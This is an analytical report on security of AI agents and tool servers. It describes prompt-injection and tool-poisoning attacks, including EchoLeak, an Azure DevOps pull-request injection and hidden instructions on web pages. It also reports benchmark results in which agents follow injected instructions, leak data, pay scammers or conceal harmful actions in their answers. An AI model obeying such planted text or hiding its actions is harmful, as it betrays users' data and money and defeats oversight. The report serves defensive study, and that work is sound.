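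Both studies measure changes to the registry's records. A description in these records has at most 100 characters and is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads, which the registry does not store. A server can therefore rewrite every tool it offers without appearing in either study's count.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for known kinds of weakness. The scanner flagged possible command injection in 152 servers, or 1.06 per cent. Only seven of the 42 flagged cases that Kraishan checked by hand were real. Multiplying 1.06 per cent by seven in 42 gives 0.18 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.32. The scanner looks for suspicious patterns in code, but it can't trace whether a caller's text reaches a command. Missing protection against outside callers is easier to recognise, and the rate for that flaw fell only from 9.57 to 6.83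 per cent.

One person did all the labelling. The correction removes false alarms but does not add flaws that the scanner missed, so 0.18 per cent is a cautious estimate. The sixfold reduction is still a good reason to be careful with uncorrected scans, including Padilla's count of command injection on internet-facing servers.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan sees both as signs of an immature development process. If so, silent changes would be an easy-to-check sign that a server needs a closer look.

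### Tying approval to the reviewed code

Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply only to the exact code that someone examined. A framework can enforce this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes whenever the file does. When the user approves a tool, the framework stores hashes of the tool and the packages it depends on, and it recomputes them before running the tool. If the hashes differ, the approval no longer applies. Under this rule, postmark-mcp 1.0.16 could not have run on an approval given to 1.0.15.

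A matching hash proves only that the code is the same as before, so code that was unsafe when it was approved will still pass. A framework that refuses every new version also refuses security fixes. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires a hash for a package format called MCPB, and clients check it before installation. The publisher provides that hash, so a match shows that the file arrived intact, but not that anyone reviewed it.

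Hashing does not work for remote servers, because the user has no access to the code. *ProbeID* offers a partial substitute, which is to repeat earlier calls and reject any tool whose answers have changed. In a simulated malicious update across 16 tasks, this reduced corrupted calls from 93 to 20. It rejected three of the seven tools that had really changed. For three of the four it accepted, there was only one earlier call to compare. The method would not have detected postmark-mcp, whose answers remained correct.

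Signatures and provenance records help users check where a package came from. A signature shows that someone with access to a particular signing key or identity approved the file. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source repository and build system produced the file. If users had required a record that pointed to Postmark's own repository, the impostor could not have supplied one. But a real maintainer who decides to publish malicious code passes both checks.

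An outsider who gets into the build system can also publish malicious packages with valid provenance records. In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the legitimate release process of TanStack, a family of web development libraries, and published 84 malicious package files. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for provenance, the files carried valid records that correctly named the repository and release process they came from. SLSA's stricter level requires build systems to keep builds from influencing one another and from reaching signing credentials, which the project says would have stopped this attack. Even at that level, a record doesn't show whether the source code is harmless. SLSA also notes that both build runs involved had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

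Even with hashes and provenance, somebody must decide whether a new version is acceptable. Asking the user each time is burdensome. Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 server packages and counted how many approvals different rules would have required. Requiring a new approval whenever a tool's description or list of accepted inputs changed would have produced 2,004 requests over 565 updates. Almost all of these requests came from third-party servers, at about eight per update, and people who see that many will probably stop reading them.

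Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a tool begins to accept inputs that it previously refused, which would have required 645 approvals. Their example is an update to Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on the user's computer. The update let the caller choose which command interpreter to use. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility test, but a restriction written for one interpreter might not hold in another. The proposed rule catches this change because the new option appears in the list of inputs. Like every other rule they tested, it misses code changes that leave that list unchanged.

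Automated checks of the code itself can take some of the work off the user, but the ones that Kan and colleagues tried all made mistakes:

- A similarity check compared each new file with the old one. When they set it strictly enough to stop all three malicious updates, it also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones. When they relaxed it until all 40 passed, it stopped only one of the three.
- A code reviewer based on a language model rejected 98 per cent of one set of malicious updates but missed most of another. Two other scanners did worse: in each test they either rejected every package, malicious and legitimate alike, or accepted every one.
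- A runtime audit, which runs the tool in isolation and watches what it does, raised an alarm in all 30 audits of altered tools and in none of 30 audits of harmless ones. In further tests, however, it cleared an altered tool that went on to do harm in ordinary use. An audit in a test on long documents took almost two minutes on average, compared with 18 seconds for a code review.

Companies that scan registries have to decide which servers to recheck. Bharti tested rechecking those that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5 per cent found only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and it could not cover new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the hash of its description changes, and also scanning the whole registry regularly.

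Because a bad update can pass all of these checks, Kan and colleagues also recommend confinement, which limits what a tool can do while it runs. A tool that tidies up text needs no network access, so it still works when that access is blocked. A mail tool needs permission to send mail, and unless the limits also cover recipients, it can use that permission to send a copy of a message to a stranger.

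## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and retrieved data

Unlike altered tool code, which causes harm as soon as the framework runs it, an altered tool description or a hostile email, ticket or web page causes harm only if a model acts on it. Attacks that depend on the model in this way all follow much the same steps through the agent, and a defence can interrupt them at any step.

### From a stranger's text to a data leak

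The attack starts with someone who can write text that the agent will later read. For the mail assistant, that is anyone who knows the user's address. The framework then delivers the text to the model, for example when the search for Dana's reply also returns a stranger's message. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that injected instructions may take effect without any input from the user. This could happen when the mail assistant sorts the inbox overnight.

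The model then either reports the hidden instructions or follows them. Only this step depends on the model's judgement, and models differ widely in how often they get it wrong. A model that follows the instructions typically requests one tool call to fetch private data and another to send it, and the framework runs both with the user's credentials.

Finally, the data has to reach a place where the attacker can read it. An outgoing email is the obvious way, but a tool that seems to keep data inside an organisation can also leak it. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes such a leak in a tool server that Anthropic published, but no longer maintains, for the chat service Slack. Even if the agent posts only to a private channel, Slack fetches any link in the message to build a preview. The request goes to the server in the link and carries any data the model put in the address. Switching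 off previews for the agent's messages would prevent this leak regardless of what the model writes.

### Where the text can come in

The entry points differ mainly in who can write to them and how often the model reads them.

| Entry point | Who can write the text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The tool's author, or anyone who takes over its releases | In every request that offers the tool |
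| Tool results | The server's operator, and anyone whose data the tool returns | After a call to the tool |
| Mail and documents | Anyone who can send a message or share a file | When a search or summary includes it |
| Repositories and tickets | Contributors, and in public projects often anyone with an account | When the agent reviews code or sorts tickets |
| Web pages | The site's owner, suppliers of embedded content, and people who post comments | When the agent opens the page |
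| Stored memory | Indirectly, the author of anything the agent has made notes on | In later sessions |
| Messages from other agents | Indirectly, the author of anything the other agent has read | When one agent passes work to another |

Few people have the access to write a tool description, but their text goes into the most authoritative part of the model's input and stays there. Almost anyone can send a message to an inbox, though the model sees it only when something retrieves it.

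A trustworthy source can also carry untrustworthy text. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists malicious websites, third-party content embedded in other sites, and user reviews as places where a browser agent may encounter injected instructions. Letting the agent visit only reputable shops does not solve the problem, because product reviews on their sites can still contain such instructions.

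Email is the easiest entry point to test. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney fixed the criteria for success in advance, then sent ordinary and injected emails through a single summarizer. The summarizer followed the injected instructions every time. However, it had no defences, so the result is weak evidence of how commercial mail assistants would behave.

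Messages from other agents can hide where a piece of text came from, just as saved notes can. When one agent summarizes a web page for another, the second agent receives the summary as a message from a fellow agent, even though the content came from an outside source. Gibney mentions an earlier demonstration by the same company, Forcepoint, in which injected text manipulated a mail system made up of several agents. A framework could record where each note or message came from, but it would have to carry that record through every summary and rewrite.

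### How one tool's description can misdirect another

The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible. Six days later the company published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration in which the poisoned tool and the tool that held the private data came from different servers.

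The agent in the demonstration was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted server. The untrusted server caused the agent to disclose the user's message history. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because it protects messages in transit between devices, and the agent, like the user, read them after decryption.

The protocol kept the two servers apart, but the model still read their tool descriptions in the same input, where a description for one tool can affect how the model uses another. Legitimate descriptions often refer to other tools, for example to say that the model should look up a contact before sending a message. A poisoned description can likewise change how the model uses a trusted tool, even if the model never calls the poisoned one.

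Perfect code in the WhatsApp server would not have prevented the theft, and a review of that server alone would have found nothing wrong. A poisoned description can do more than malicious code on the untrusted server, because the code can directly use only that server's access, while the description can get the agent to use any of its tools.

Data can also leak through the poisoned tool itself. Willison illustrates this with a simple calculator whose author receives whatever the model passes to it, including private data unrelated to the sum. The user still gets the right answer. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* likewise notes that the agent may appear to complete its task normally, and that the tool's name and the summary shown to users can stay the same while the text the model reads changes.

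In June 2026, Microsoft warned that an agent cannot tell whether an instruction came from its owner or from an upstream maintainer who inserted it. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved publishers and servers, enable only the tools an agent needs, and scan tool descriptions for attacks. The first two measures reduce the number of people who can write into the model's input, while scanning helps only if the scanner recognises the malicious text.

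### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving passages from their mail and files. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could extract company data from Copilot by sending an email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), and it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI product, meaning the attack did not rely on any particular action by the victim.

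The attack crossed four boundaries:

- Outside mail and internal information shared one input. Copilot's retrieval could place a stranger's email beside confidential company data. Aim Labs calls the result a "scope violation", because text from outside gained influence over material its author had no right to see.
- The model followed instructions in the email, although it should have treated the email as information.
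- Copilot's permission checks did not stop the leak. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot is built to follow strict permission rules. Those rules determine what the employee may see, and the employee was entitled to the data. They did not ask whether the email's sender was.
- The answer could carry data out of the company. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the model put private data into the address of a link that led to the attacker's server.

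Accounts of this last step differ. Willison writes that the data leaves when someone clicks the link, which does not fit the description "zero-click". For the attack to work without a click, some software would have to request the address automatically, as Slack does when it builds a preview.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

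INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public vulnerability record, which describes the flaw in one sentence as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The record does not show what Microsoft changed to fix it. If Microsoft stopped data from leaving through links, the fix also stops other emails that try to use that route. If it only improved the detection of malicious text, an email that the detector misses could still get through.

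The record lists EchoLeak as command injection, the same broad category as some of the faulty code in tool servers. The shared category is misleading for the same reason as the comparison with SQL injection. Copilot's model had no separation between commands and data, so there was none for a fix to restore.

### A code review with the reviewer's permissions

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where companies store code, run automated builds (called pipelines) and keep internal wikis. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, and a colleague reviews it. Microsoft also provides a tool server that lets a coding agent help with the review.

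*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated in July 2026. An attacker with access to only one project hid instructions in the description of a pull request. The reviewer could not see them on the page, but the tool server passed them to the reviewer's agent. When the reviewer asked the agent for a review, it accessed a pipeline in a second project, retrieved confidential wiki text from that project, and posted the text as a reply to the pull request, where the attacker could read it.

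The author had no access to the second project, but the agent worked with the permissions of the reviewer, who did, so each request was valid. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the reviewer's account in place of the compiler's licence. Because the data never had to leave Azure DevOps, a firewall that stopped the agent from contacting outside servers would not have helped. Credentials limited to the project under review would have prevented the agent from reading the wiki text.

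Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. The tools that returned pipeline and wiki content used it, but the one that returned pull request descriptions did not. This was an ordinary programming inconsistency that Microsoft could correct in one tool, and Underhill understates it by presenting the case as an attack on trust between people and agents rather than on a software vulnerability. Even after a correction, whether hidden instructions were followed would still depend on the model, and the researchers say that spotlighting makes such attacks harder without ruling them out. Underhill reports that Microsoft had acknowledged and triaged the finding, but does not mention a completed fix.

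In this demonstration, a reviewer starts the process. But some companies have an agent review every pull request automatically, and at those companies the person who opens the pull request could trigger the whole sequence alone.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

EchoLeak and the Azure DevOps attack were researchers' demonstrations. To find out what other people are attempting, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches came from articles that explain prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place and then reviewed the remaining cases by hand.

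Many of the real instructions were pranks. Others were meant to make AI systems add helpful context to a summary, promote a business, or stay away from the site. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by simple methods that Google thought unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. The search also left out most social media, which Common Crawl does not collect.

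Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, reported ten cases for Forcepoint in the same month and drew a more alarming conclusion. One page told agents to pay $5,000, and another to delete files. Sewani believes attackers are actively using such pages and takes the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. But some of the ten look like jokes or self-promotion. One supposed attempt to steal a key mentions the kind of token players hunt for in security competitions, so it may come from one. Sewani names no victim, and Forcepoint sells protection against these pages.

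The fullest count of instructions to AI systems on web pages is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. About half of the 31,206 matches were false positives. The other 15,387 were instructions to AI systems, on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts (roughly, separate websites).

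| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

An instruction could have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and the prevention of reuse as defensive, but the totals imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts appear in both groups. Many of the "offensive" instructions may therefore come from site owners who want to make their pages useless to companies that copy them.

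In the Common Crawl part of the sample, site operators placed 80.6 per cent of the instructions. People with listings on someone else's site, such as job adverts, placed 17.6 per cent, and commenters placed 1.8 per cent. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an instruction in that copy.

The counts depend a good deal on the unit, because many instructions share a template. One template that sends users to another website accounts for 1,262 instructions, all on a single host, and 54 templates cover 95 per cent of the sample. Sewani suspects that this repetition reflects organised tooling, but site owners copying a snippet from one another would produce the same pattern. About eight in a million of the Common Crawl pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched contained an instruction. This is a minimum, because the search used known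 English phrases and could not detect sites that show the text only to AI agents.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The share was highest, at 3.9 per cent, when software had reduced the page to plain text. The researchers think this removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. With the page's full HTML the share was 1.1 per cent, but about a fifth of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs the model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

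These models had no tools, so following a hidden instruction could only spoil a summary, and the experiment does not measure how often an agent would send money or delete files. The results suggest that most of the hidden instructions now on the web are too crude to affect a good model, which agrees with Google's assessment.

None of these three studies documents a person or company that lost data or money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for agents, but a trap is evidence only of an attempt. At least one report describes a real attack through another entry point, though it comes from a personal blog, which is weak evidence for the details. The blogger, writing as astral100, says the incident began on 28 January 2026, when an attacker opened an issue in the public repository of Cline, a coding assistant,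 and ended with one AI agent installing another.

The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that these attacks are rare. Web archives do not contain private mail or company repositories, which are better places than public web pages to attack an agent with access to something valuable. A successful attack may also leave no obvious trace, since the logs would record an authorized user's agent making authorized requests.

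### Tools supplied by websites

Websites have so far mostly given agents text to read. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets a site supply tools as well, such as one that searches for flights or adds an item to a basket. The agent can then call the tool directly instead of finding the right button. In October 2026, Google was still offering WebMCP in Chrome as a trial and warning that it might change (Google, 2026).

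Someone has to choose and install an ordinary tool server, but a WebMCP tool loads when the agent opens a page, so the user loses a step that offered some protection. The agent may also be logged in to the user's accounts at the time. In guidance for developers of such agents, Google (2026) warns that a malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description, and that an honest site's tool can return hostile text that someone else wrote, such as a user comment. Google also states that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself".

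Google recommends that developers limit the agent to websites relevant to the task, reject overlong tool results, and ask the user to confirm actions. It also recommends model-level defences such as spotlighting, filters, and a second model that compares each planned call with the user's request. Google lists telling the model to follow a site's warning label as a deterministic control. That seems misplaced, because the label works only if the model follows the instruction.

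The website supplies the labels. Google's (2026) companion guidance asks sites to mark tools that return outside content, tools with serious consequences, and tools that only read data. An honest shop can use the first label to warn agents about its product reviews, but a dishonest shop can mislabel its tools, as an untrusted tool server can. Google tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly states otherwise, but this exception relies on text that the site wrote. For an unfamiliar site, it would be safer to ignore the exception and request confirmation anyway.

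Even an honest site owner may not control all of the site's tools. Most large websites load scripts from other companies, for example to show ads or count visitors. Chang, Yu and Yeh (2026) found that such a script can add WebMCP tools during a user's session, a threat they call mid-session tool injection. Browsers generally run an embedded script with the same rights as the page that loaded it, so the new tool would appear to belong to the site, and limiting the agent to relevant websites would not exclude it. A confirmation request could still stop a harmful call if it showed the user what the tool was about to do rather than just repeating the tool's own description.

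## What changes when the language model is replaced

Many agent frameworks let users choose the model, so someone who worries about hidden instructions can switch in an afternoon to a model with a better record of resisting them. The agent keeps the same tools, credentials and inbox. How much safer the switch makes it depends on how much of the risk came from the model.

### What a fair comparison needs

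An experimenter can measure the effect of the model by changing only the model while keeping the tools, permissions, user's task and injected text the same, or measure the effect of the framework by keeping the model and changing the software around it. Comparing finished products doesn't separate the two effects, because products usually differ in both model and framework. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of tool poisoning on seven products. Three of them (Claude Desktop, Claude Code and the coding extension Continue) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference among those three would point to the framework. A difference between Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, could come from the model or the framework.

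Even a well-matched test can mislead, because a model that is bad at the user's task may never reach the injected text, or may try to follow it and fail. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models in one framework on command-line tasks. Attacks succeeded in between 3.2 and 41.9 per cent of attacked runs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending cap had cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as resistance.

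The comparison between models also depends on where the injected text came from. Text refined against one model is a harder test of that model than of the others. Giving every model the same fixed text allows an exact comparison, but letting attackers adapt their text to each model better shows what a determined attacker could do.

Replacing the model can change an attack's success rate more than rewording the attack does. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tested eight framings of the same request, keeping the task, the injection point and the requested action constant. Average success ranged from about 13 per cent for GPT-5.4 to about 94 per cent for a Qwen model, while the framings typically differed by less than 20 percentage points within any one model. Eight framings are few, though, and a real attacker can keep trying others.

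### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, competing for a share of $40,000.

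Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents, and 8 used agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker could fill in a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read.

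In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. By this measure, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.0 and 1.3 per cent.

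A seventeenfold difference is a good reason to care which model an agent uses, but the gap is smaller when measured by the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. The final results cover 37 scenarios, because Gray Swan left out four from a preliminary round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker would have about the same chance after 11 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

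Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have produced a success. Only 13 did, so the successful attacks were probably concentrated in scenarios that suited the attackers. A company can't assume that the average rate applies to its own agent, which may resemble one of those 13 scenarios or one of the other 24.

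The headline rates also leave out a good deal of harm, because an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent concealed what it had done. If the mail assistant forwards private letters to a stranger, the stranger has them even if the assistant's summary mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice the rate of attacks counted as successes against it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in between 1 and 3 per cent of attempts.

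Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Most models ran with thinking disabled. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, since more skilled or better-funded attackers might have done better than these 464 people.

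Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), so it would have been hard to favour one model during the attacks. The choice of scenarios could still have helped some models more than others.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and those that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on it 1 to 5 per cent of the time.

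Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a basic weakness that language models share in how they follow instructions. Other causes could produce the same pattern.

The scenarios may explain part of the difference. The 44 attacks come only from the minority of scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed, and these are probably the ones in which any model is easiest to mislead. The attacks on Qwen3 VL come from a wider range, including scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Comparing attacks within the same scenarios would show how much of the difference remains.

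One-way transfer could also occur without the models sharing a specific defect. If attacks vary in strength and models vary in resistance, an attack that beats the most resistant model will also beat the others, while one that barely beats the least resistant model will fail on the rest. If this were the explanation, the 44 attacks should have worked on the other models nearly every time, and they did not. But attacks often fail when repeated even on the model they first broke, and each attack was rerun only once on each model, so chance could explain the shortfall.

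Participants also reused their own ideas. Someone whose attack worked on one model could adjust it for the next, so participants may have tried some of the 44 on Claude Opus 4.5 because they had already worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks, and in four of them every attack came from a single person. The largest group covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The reruns are still valid because each model received the same text, but the 2,679 attacks represent far fewer independent discoveries.

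The shared weakness is therefore plausible but unproven. There is stronger evidence that text which misleads a strong model will often mislead its replacement too. If a company adds a second model from another vendor to check the first, the same text may mislead both.

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success on 13 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). The more capable models in this sample were slightly harder to attack, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. With 13 models, it would have had to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on the first and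 4.8 per cent on the second. Dziemian and colleagues attribute such differences to how each company trains its models. The low rates across the Claude family fit that explanation, although the competition did not vary the training itself.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same one-way transfer of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition, which covered 22 models and 1.8 million attempts. Models from the same company also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so switching to another model from that company may change less than switching to a competitor's. Every model in the 2025 competition failed at least once on every target behaviour. The later result of 13 out of 37 looks like progress by comparison, but the rules differed, because the earlier competition also allowed attacks through direct chat and did not require concealment.

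### Whether more capable models are easier to mislead

Tests of poisoned tool descriptions were less encouraging about model capability. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 45 real tool servers with 353 genuine tools. In each case, the model saw a poisoned description beside a server's real tools and received a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the model then tried to use a genuine tool to carry out the poisoned description's instructions.

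Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5 per cent of valid responses. The highest rate was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused outright less than 3 per cent of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text.

The mean may understate the danger, because in 18.9 per cent of failed attacks the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but such a call could still send data to the tool's author. The mean could also overstate the danger, because they recorded only the calls that models requested, and a framework might have blocked some of them.

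MCPTox also tested injected text from an older benchmark, moving it from tool results into tool descriptions. The older text succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases on a model that MCPTox's own cases misled 41.8 per cent of the time. A model's good score on hostile tool results is therefore weak evidence that it handles hostile tool descriptions well.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their evidence comes mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes and can run with reasoning on or off. The table shows the attack's average success rate in per cent.

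| Qwen3 model, by billions of parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| 14 | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| 32 | 23.7 | 58.5 |
| 235 | 17.2 | 50.6 |

Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. The effect of size is much less clear. The 32-billion-parameter model was easier to mislead than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was the hardest to mislead, and the largest model resisted attacks better than the second largest. Some weak models may also have low rates because they don't understand a poisoned description well enough to act on it.

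Results from newer models do not support the general claim. In the Gray Swan reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded less often with thinking on (30 per cent) than with it off (35 per cent). In the tool-update study by Kan and colleagues, DeepSeek's model was also harder to mislead with thinking on. The rerun attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent against its predecessor. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model was the most resistant.

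Newer models are not reliably more resistant to attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 41.9 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 17.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They also succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3 per cent) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4 per cent). GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, but it often carried out the injected instructions as if they were part of that task, which is the behaviour Wang and colleagues had in mind. Across the models, though, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, tended to be less vulnerable. The correlation with attack success was −0.28, similar to the negative correlation found in the competition. Capability alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, and anyone considering an upgrade needs to test the particular version.

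### A real scam page and 26 models

The tests so far used text that researchers or contestants had written. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler tested several models on a page from a live scam. Its report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes a page disguised as documentation for a software library, with hidden text that presented a small payment as a routine step towards getting access. The company built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, ran it in a sandbox with no real money, and set no spending limit.

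Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the model changed, so the comparison is fair, but it covers a single page. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so some of the 22 that did not pay might do so on another try. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so even those payments would not show that an agent had been deceived.

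Changing the model would have helped the owners of four of these agents. A spending limit would have capped the loss for all 26.

Zscaler's second test used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate when it appeared among other sources that did not include the official site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake when given only the fake. When the official site was included, all 26 models got it right. Better information from the framework thus corrected both errors without changing the model.

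### The same model in a different framework

The reverse experiment, keeping the model and changing the framework, shows how far a model's results carry over from one framework to another. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a grid of 18 models and 12 frameworks, tested over three days in July 2026 with identical system prompts and tool definitions. In six of the frameworks, average success ranged from 4.6 per cent in AG2 to 24.1 per cent in LlamaIndex. AG2 accounts for most of that spread, since the other four were between 16.6 and 23.7 per cent.

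In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the language model and the agent framework separately. In OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, attacks succeeded in 40.0 per cent of 120 test cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 75.0 per cent with GPT-5.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other frameworks, attacks succeeded in 45.8 and 48.6 per cent of cases. The most dangerous entry point also seemed to change with the framework. Attacks worked best through skill files, which hold saved procedures for the agent, in OpenClaw and through email in Nanobot.

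Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and framework. They may well be right, but the 8.6-point gap between frameworks could be chance, since each framework was tested on at most 120 cases. The 35-point gap between models is too large to be chance.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger drop between frameworks. They took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple framework and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI with the same model and task. Only 102 (22.4 per cent) succeeded again.

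Some of that drop would have occurred even in the original framework, because successful attacks often fail when repeated. Nguyen and colleagues also did not retry the attacks that had failed the first time, some of which might have worked in the new setting. In addition, GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5 per cent of its tasks in Claude Code and 13.6 per cent in Codex CLI, so in many runs it may have failed before it could act on the injected text. The 22.4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that Claude Code and Codex CLI are safer, though it is good evidence that attack rates from one framework do not carry over to another.

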